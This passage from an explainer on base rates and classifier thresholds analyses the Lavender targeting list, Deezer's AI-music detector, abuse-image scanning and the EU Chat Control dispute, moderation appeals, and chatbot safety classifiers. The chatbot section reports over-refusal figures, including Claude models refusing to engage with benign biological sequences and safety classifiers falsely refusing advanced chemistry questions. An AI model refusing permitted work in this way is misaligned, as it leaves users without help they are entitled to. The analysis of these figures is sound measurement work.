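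The 10% would also change if the threshold stayed the same but the population changed. If militants made up 0.5% of the population instead of 2%, precision at a threshold of 3.74 would fall from 90% to 69%. The base rate in an area can also rise, as when civilians leave and fighters stay. But flight and bombardment also change people's behaviour. A book by Unit 8200's commander includes frequent changes of phone and address among the signs of militancy, and in a war civilians do both. That breaks the prior-shift assumption, so correcting for the base rate wouldn't be enough.

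To find the error rate after lowering a threshold, staff would have to check a new sample from the people just added. A sample of 100 would easily reveal the fall from 90% to 66% in the second row. The published accounts describe one check of several hundred people but don't give the threshold used at the time.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The same senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that the person was male. At that pace, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The IDF says its procedures require a full examination by an analyst.

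Checking for a male voice catches some mistakes, because the army assumed that the military wings had no women. If half of the wrongly flagged people were women, the check would raise precision from 90% to about 95%. But it can't catch wrongly flagged men, and their number grows as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 2.0 in the table, 53% of the people left on the list would be wrongly flagged even after removing half the errors.

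The officers said that they began with fuller checks and dropped them after seeing that Lavender was usually right. Their experience with one base rate had shaped how hard they looked, as it does for searchers who rarely see a target. Another officer defended the short check by saying that junior militants weren't worth the time. That argument has some force as a way of rationing analysts, but if a junior militant poses little threat, sparing one by mistake does little harm, and the cost rule then requires stronger evidence before an attack.

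### The presumption of civilian status as an error cost

Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume people are civilians. Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies this presumption in cases of doubt, though neither Israel nor the United States has ratified it. Under the cost rule, the presumption makes wrongly attacking a civilian much worse than wrongly sparing a fighter. If it is nine times worse, an attack requires a 90% probability that the target is a fighter, and if it is 99 times worse, 99%.

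The translation rules out some bad arguments. One source said that mistakes were "treated statistically", so an officer unsure about a particular person could proceed because the list was accurate enough overall. Like the law, the cost rule doesn't allow this, because it applies to each person's own probability. At a threshold of 3.0 in the table, 71% of the people on the list are militants, but the person at the bottom has only a 53% chance of being one.

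The cost rule also fails because it lets the importance of a target make up for weak evidence of identity. Suppose the cut-off is 90% for an ordinary fighter, and missing a commander is ten times as bad as missing an ordinary fighter. The cut-off for a suspected commander then falls to 47%, so the rule would permit attacking someone who is more likely than not a civilian. A presumption about status is supposed to prevent a target's importance from outweighing doubt about their identity.

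A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An estimate of 95% may come from several independent sources or from one phone number that passed to a new user last week. The cost rule gives the same decision in both cases, but a cautious person would investigate the second further. The legal duty to take feasible precautions before an attack also supports investigating further.

Then there are the other people in the building. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies using fixed categories and says that it assesses every strike individually. If a strike will kill n bystanders whether or not the target is a militant, and sparing a militant is as bad as m civilian deaths, attacking has the lower expected cost when:

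p ≥ (n + 1) / (m + 1)

With no bystanders, a cut-off of 90% implies that sparing a militant is as bad as a ninth of a civilian death. If the strike would also kill 15 bystanders, the same cut-off implies that sparing the militant is as bad as nearly 17 civilian deaths. The law covers bystander deaths under a separate test, proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against the attack's military advantage. Merging this test with identification would make it easier to overlook bystander deaths when confidence about the target is high. One officer described a militant at home with ten civilians. If identification is 90% accurate and such strikes kill everyone in the home, only about 8% of the people killed would be militants.

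### Labels that come from the strikes themselves

In most settings, the correct labels eventually become known. After a strike, that happens only if someone establishes who died. RUSI reports that, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army stopped doing damage assessments for junior militants. RUSI notes that a model without such feedback repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions change.

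Incomplete feedback can be worse than none. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article about US drone strikes in Yemen, says that the US has admitted attacking people whose identities it didn't know. Suppose a force kills 100 people on its list, 60 of them militants, and later identifies 30 of the militants and 10 of the civilians. Its measured precision then depends on what it assumes about the other 60 people.

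| Treatment of the unidentified dead | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| Count them as combatants | 90% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count them as civilians | 30% |
| True figure | 60% |

If officials count the unidentified as combatants, a list that is 40% wrong appears to be 10% wrong, and they could use that apparent success to justify a lower threshold. If the model is then retrained on those labels, the 30 unidentified civilians would enter the data as confirmed militants, and the model would give higher scores to people who resemble them. The reasoning is most circular if an official treats someone's place on the target list as evidence that they were a combatant.

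These labels can't be used to calculate sensitivity or the false-positive rate because they come only from flagged cases. When a civilian gets a low score, there is no record that the score was correct, and a militant with a low score is identified only after fighting or being captured.

Even when a strike clearly killed civilians, it may not be clear what went wrong. On 28 February 2026, US forces hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Early coverage focused on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years led to the strike. Recording such a case as a classifier's false positive would blame the wrong cause and lead to the wrong correction.

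A more reliable audit would start before any attack. Analysts who can't see the scores would investigate a random sample of people from every part of the scale, including below the threshold, using sources the model didn't have. They would keep "unknown" as a separate label and report a range, which would be 30% to 90% for the 100 deaths above. If the top of that range is acceptable and the bottom is not, the force doesn't yet know enough to use the threshold.

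## Content moderation when users and policies change the base rate

Online platforms get far more feedback on whether their classifiers were right than armed forces, which may get none. But the platforms' own filters produce some of that feedback. People change what they upload after losing a post, a song or an account, so a filter can alter the base rate that its operator used to set the threshold.

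### AI-generated music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, which make up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have such music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none.

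These figures are compatible because they count different things. If each track in a playlist has a 0.4% chance of being AI-generated, a playlist of 200 tracks has a 55% chance of containing at least one AI-generated track.

The base rate has to use the same unit as the decision, whether that is an upload, a stream or a listener. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones. Its precision would be 95% on uploads if half of them are AI-generated, but only 28% on streams if 2% of them are. The 28% figure assumes that error rates are the same for streams as for uploads, which may not hold, since one wrongly flagged hit song could produce millions of false flags. Classifying listeners is harder still because errors accumulate across tracks. With a false-positive rate of 1% per track, a listener with 200 human-made tracks would have an 87% chance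 of at least one false flag.

The AI-generated share of uploads has also changed quickly. The table uses Deezer's own releases and three news reports: Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*, Engadget's *Deezer reports 18 percent of the music uploaded to its service* (2025) and Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

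| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | Engadget |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | Deezer |
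| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 | Deezer |

Human musicians upload about as much as before, while AI uploads have grown ninefold. In 17 months, the odds that a new track is AI-generated rose from 1:9 to about 1:1. Evidence that justified a 10% probability of AI generation at the start would justify about 50% at the end.

Deezer's detector is accurate enough for this to make little difference to its decisions. In its July release, Deezer (2026) says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, precision on uploads was above 99.9% even in January 2025. The release also gives an accuracy of 99.8%, but by the accuracy formula that would require a test set containing only AI tracks, so the figure is probably the sensitivity. The error rates may not hold for new music generators, and any AI track the detector misses counts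 as human in the table.

At 90,000 human tracks a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 produces nine false flags a day, or about 3,300 a year. Precision improves as AI uploads grow, but a human musician's chance of getting a false flag stays the same.

False flags have also become more harmful. At first, Deezer only labelled flagged tracks and stopped recommending them. In July it announced that it would also delete AI tracks that had gone six months without a stream. A track that Deezer doesn't recommend gets fewer streams, so a false flag makes the track more likely to qualify for deletion. Under the cost rule, the threshold should be higher when each false flag does more harm.

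### Musicians' complaints

The most prominent complaints concern other companies' detectors. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) lists SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud as tools that have flagged human-made songs. Electronic music gets the most false flags, including tracks from the 1980s. Some independent platforms ban AI music, so a falsely flagged artist can lose income as well as reputation.

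These complaints, like writers' complaints about AI-text detectors, can't provide a false-positive rate, but the 1980s tracks suggest an easy way to measure one. No song from that decade came from a modern AI generator, so every flag on one is an error and nobody has to label the tracks. By the rule of three, 30,000 old tracks without a single flag would put the false-positive rate for old music below 1 in 10,000. Testing each genre separately would show whether most of the errors affect electronic musicians. Because production methods have changed, this test would supplement one on recent human music, not replace it.

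King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, objects that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict, even when a song scores "93% human". If the detector was trained on equal numbers of human and AI-generated songs, that score means a 7% chance of AI generation on a platform where half the uploads are AI-generated, but less than a 1% chance where only 10% are. A platform that bans AI music probably receives less of it, so a song with the same score there is even more likely to be human-made.

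### Matching known abuse images and classifying new ones

Platforms search for child sexual abuse images in two main ways. Matching compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with a database of confirmed images. A classifier assesses pictures that nobody has confirmed, so it must recognise both sexual content and a child's age. Some systems also look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes.

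Suppose a service handles 100 million images a day, including 1,000 known abuse images and 1,000 new ones. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Method | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known images | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Classifying new images | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |

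The two kinds of image are equally rare here, so the difference comes entirely from the false-positive rate. The innocent images that the classifier is most likely to flag are also private, such as a family's pictures of a child in the bath. If staff check every flag before reporting it to the police, they prevent some wrongful reports but have to look at 100,000 innocent people's images a day.

### Requiring several matches

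Apple's 2021 design for scanning users' photos required several matches before anyone reviewed an account. Requiring several matches can make false alarms extremely rare, but only if errors on different photos are independent. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

Suppose there are 100 million innocent accounts with 10,000 photos each, and the false-match rate is one in a million per photo. The average account then has 0.01 false matches. The table gives the number of innocent accounts flagged under three assumptions. In the "bursts of five" column, people take photos in groups of five so alike that either all of them match or none do. In the last column, one account in 1,000 has a false-match rate 100 times the normal rate, perhaps because its owner takes many pictures of children at the beach.

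| Matches required | Independent errors | Bursts of five | A few high-risk accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995,000 | 200,000 | 1,057,000 |
| 2 | 4,970 | 200,000 | 31,400 |
| 3 | 17 | 200,000 | 8,050 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 200,000 | 1,900 |

If errors are independent, each extra match required cuts false alarms by a factor of at least 200. If errors come in bursts, raising the requirement from one match to four does not reduce false alarms. Counting near-identical photos only once would fix this, but it would not help in the last column, where the errors come from the kind of pictures a person takes. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate per account on real collections rather than calculate it from the rate per photo.

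Errors in the database can also break independence between accounts. If someone adds a popular harmless picture by mistake, every account that has saved it gets a match at the same time.

The requirement also lowers sensitivity. A three-match rule will never flag an offender who has only two known images, or one who produces new abuse images and stores no known ones.

### The dispute over scanning in Europe

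EU law currently lets companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) identifies the legal basis as Regulation 2026/1881, an interim measure adopted in July that expires on 3 April 2028. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules too. They were due to meet on 8 December 2026, but six days earlier Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open.

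The main dispute is about whom to scan and for what. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific users, with a judge's approval. According to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), Parliament would also limit scanning to known images, while at least nine member states want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming.

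Supporters of wide scanning argue that legal uncertainty already leaves children unprotected. The European Commission says, according to the same account, that this uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale throughout the EU. Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection group, says that matching known images works and preserves privacy. The best argument for going beyond known images is that a new image may show a child whom someone is still abusing, so missing it could be much worse than missing another copy of an old one.

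Opponents object to searching people whom nobody suspects. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that in an open letter, nearly 600 scientists urge the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning leaves unclear whether mass scanning is proportionate.

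Parliament's approach would also change the base rate. In the example above, 1 image in 100,000 was a new abuse image. If the rate on suspects' accounts were 1 in 100, the same classifier's precision would rise from 0.9% to 90%. This suggests that Parliament's two limits are partly substitutes, since a classifier for new images is much easier to defend when it scans only suspects' accounts. But it would find nothing on the accounts of offenders whom nobody suspects yet.

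### Why appeals undercount errors

Companies that sell moderation tools don't always publish the figures a buyer needs. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service whose documentation gave no false-positive rate for any of the six categories tested. At a base rate of 1%, only 18% to 36% of its flags for social engineering, bullying and money-mule recruitment would be correct. The service wrongly flagged nothing in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. Only one flag in five would then be correct.

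In the same test, the false-positive rate depended heavily on the choice of harmless cases. It was 4.3% on original Ukrainian texts and 0.8% on translations from English into Ukrainian. All the false positives on the original texts came from messages that the testers had made harmless by changing a few words of a harmful one. A platform can't predict its own precision from either rate without knowing how often messages like these occur in its traffic.

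Platforms often cite successful appeals as a measure of their own errors. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 200,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and 2.5% of the correct ones, for a total of 30,000 appeals. Reviewers grant 80% of the appeals against wrongful removals and 5% of the rest, restoring 9,000 posts.

The platform could truthfully report that it reversed 0.9% of its removals or that 30% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure measures the actual error rate, which is 20%. The reversal rate depends mostly on how many people appeal, so making appeals harder would make the filter look more accurate. Many users don't appeal because they don't notice the removal, don't think a single post is worth the effort, or expect to lose. When users do appeal, reviewers who apply the same mistaken rule as the filter will uphold its errors.

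Appeals also say nothing about violations that the filter missed, so measuring both errors still takes a random audit of removed and unremoved posts.

Published prevalence figures can understate the base rate a filter faces, because they may count only the violations left after filtering. If 0.5% of new posts break the rules and the filter removes 90% of those, about 0.05% of the remaining posts are violations. The filter screens new posts, so its threshold should be based on the 0.5% rate. Using 0.05% would understate the base rate about tenfold. Platforms may also count views instead of posts, which gives widely viewed violations more weight.

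### Safety classifiers on chatbot traffic

AI companies use classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) report how often several versions of these classifiers refused requests.

| System | Cases | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
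| Improved version with the same rules | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% |
| 2026 production version | A month of live traffic | 0.05% |

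The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of the harmful requests in its test set. If all the extra refusals on live traffic were mistakes, its precision would be 99.6% on a balanced test set but only 2.4% if one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous. The 0.38% rate of extra refusals is imprecise because it amounts to only 19 of 5,000 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

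The 0.05% for the 2026 version is a flag rate, so it includes correct refusals. It puts an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused but doesn't determine precision. Out of 100,000 conversations, the system refuses 50. If only one of the 100,000 is dangerous, at least 49 of those refusals are wrong. If 30 are dangerous and the system catches them all, 20 are wrong. Anthropic could estimate precision by having experts review a random sample of refusals.

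A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and received every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one chemistry conversation in 20. The 26% on GPQA shows that advanced questions are much more likely than everyday ones to set off a false alarm. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive work.

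Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. A threshold chosen on one collection of ordinary conversations can therefore give a much lower refusal rate on another. Their production system also has two stages: a classifier that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a check that uses more. The base rate at the second stage would be at most 18 times that of the whole traffic, and only if the classifier passed on every dangerous conversation. The harmless conversations it passed on would also be unusually hard to classify.

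A chatbot's refusals are also a kind of flag. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxins and 38% of benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. A refusal by Opus 4.8 is much stronger evidence of a toxin, with a likelihood ratio of 11.5, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet 5. Yet if only one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, just 1.1% of Opus 4.8's refusals would involve one.

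### When a filter deters violations

A filter that deters people from breaking the rules lowers its own base rate. In the bell-curve example, suppose 2% of posts would break the rules without a filter, and every ten percentage points of sensitivity deter 7.5% of those violations. A miss again counts as 19 false alarms. If the operator keeps recomputing the threshold for the current base rate, the threshold settles at about 1.77, where the base rate is 1.1% and the errors are equivalent to about 1,245 false alarms per 10,000 posts.

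If the platform switched the filter off, violations would return to 2% and the cost would rise to 3,800, so the filter saves about 2,560. Assuming that violations would stay at their current rate puts the cost of flagging nobody at about 2,120 and the saving at about 870, about a third of the real figure. A small number of violations is therefore weak evidence that a filter is unnecessary.

Deterrence affects the threshold less than this suggests. The best threshold in the example is about 1.6, because a stricter filter also prevents violations, but lowering the threshold from 1.77 to 1.6 saves only 3%.

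Deezer similarly affects the share of its streams that go to AI tracks. It attributes the 1–3% share to its policy of keeping these tracks out of recommendations. If it dropped the policy because few people listen to AI tracks, the share would probably rise. Deterrence can be weak, since uploads of AI tracks grew ninefold while the detector was running. Up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and people who use software to play their own tracks don't need recommendations.

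### Campaigns and changes of policy

Coordinated campaigns can raise the base rate within hours. If violations jump from 1% of posts to 20%, prior correction lowers the bell-curve classifier's threshold from 1.83 to 0.22, and the false-positive rate rises from 3% to 41%, so ordinary users who took no part in the campaign would lose about two fifths of their posts. If the campaign comes mainly from new accounts or concerns one topic, the operator should lower the threshold only for those accounts or that topic.

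Campaign posts also tend to be copies of one another, so the classifier catches either nearly all of them or hardly any. Suppose a campaign makes up 20% of posts and every copy scores just below the threshold of 1.83. The flag rate falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, which is below the false-positive rate, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative base rate when the true one is about 21%. Reading 50 random posts would reveal the campaign.

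A platform can also change the base rate by redefining a violation. Deezer's detector looks for fully AI-generated tracks, but 80% of people in Deezer's 2026 survey also wanted labels on AI-assisted music. Counting those tracks as positives would raise the base rate. Many of them would sound largely human, so sensitivity would fall and the old test results would no longer apply.

### When users adapt

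When users try to evade a filter, they change what violations look like, so P(x|y) changes. In the bell-curve example, suppose they lower the average score of violations from 2 to 1 while the base rate stays at 1%. The threshold of 1.83 now catches 20% of violations instead of 57%. With the old sensitivity, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of only 0.3%. An operator who trusts this estimate raises the threshold to 2.4, and the filter then catches only 8% of violations.

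Changing the threshold can't restore the classifier's earlier performance. The best threshold for the new scores, 2.15, gives a cost of about 1,820 per 10,000 posts, compared with 1,155 before the change and 1,900 if nothing is flagged. The operator has to retrain the classifier on recent violations, which means finding examples that it currently misses.

Honest users may adapt too. An electronic musician whose track was wrongly flagged might avoid the sounds that caused it, just as a student might write less formally to avoid being flagged by an AI-text detector. This changes the scores of negatives, so the false-positive rate measured before the filter was introduced no longer applies.

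Inputs can also change without anyone trying to avoid the filter. The Gemini paper found that probes, small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activity, failed to generalise from short inputs in training to long ones in production.

Deterrence and avoidance both reduce the number of flags, so the flag rate alone can't be used to tell them apart, but deterrence is a reason to keep the filter and avoidance is a reason to replace it. The random audits and tests for mixed shifts described earlier can help distinguish the two. If most of the violations in an audit have low scores, users have learned to avoid the filter.
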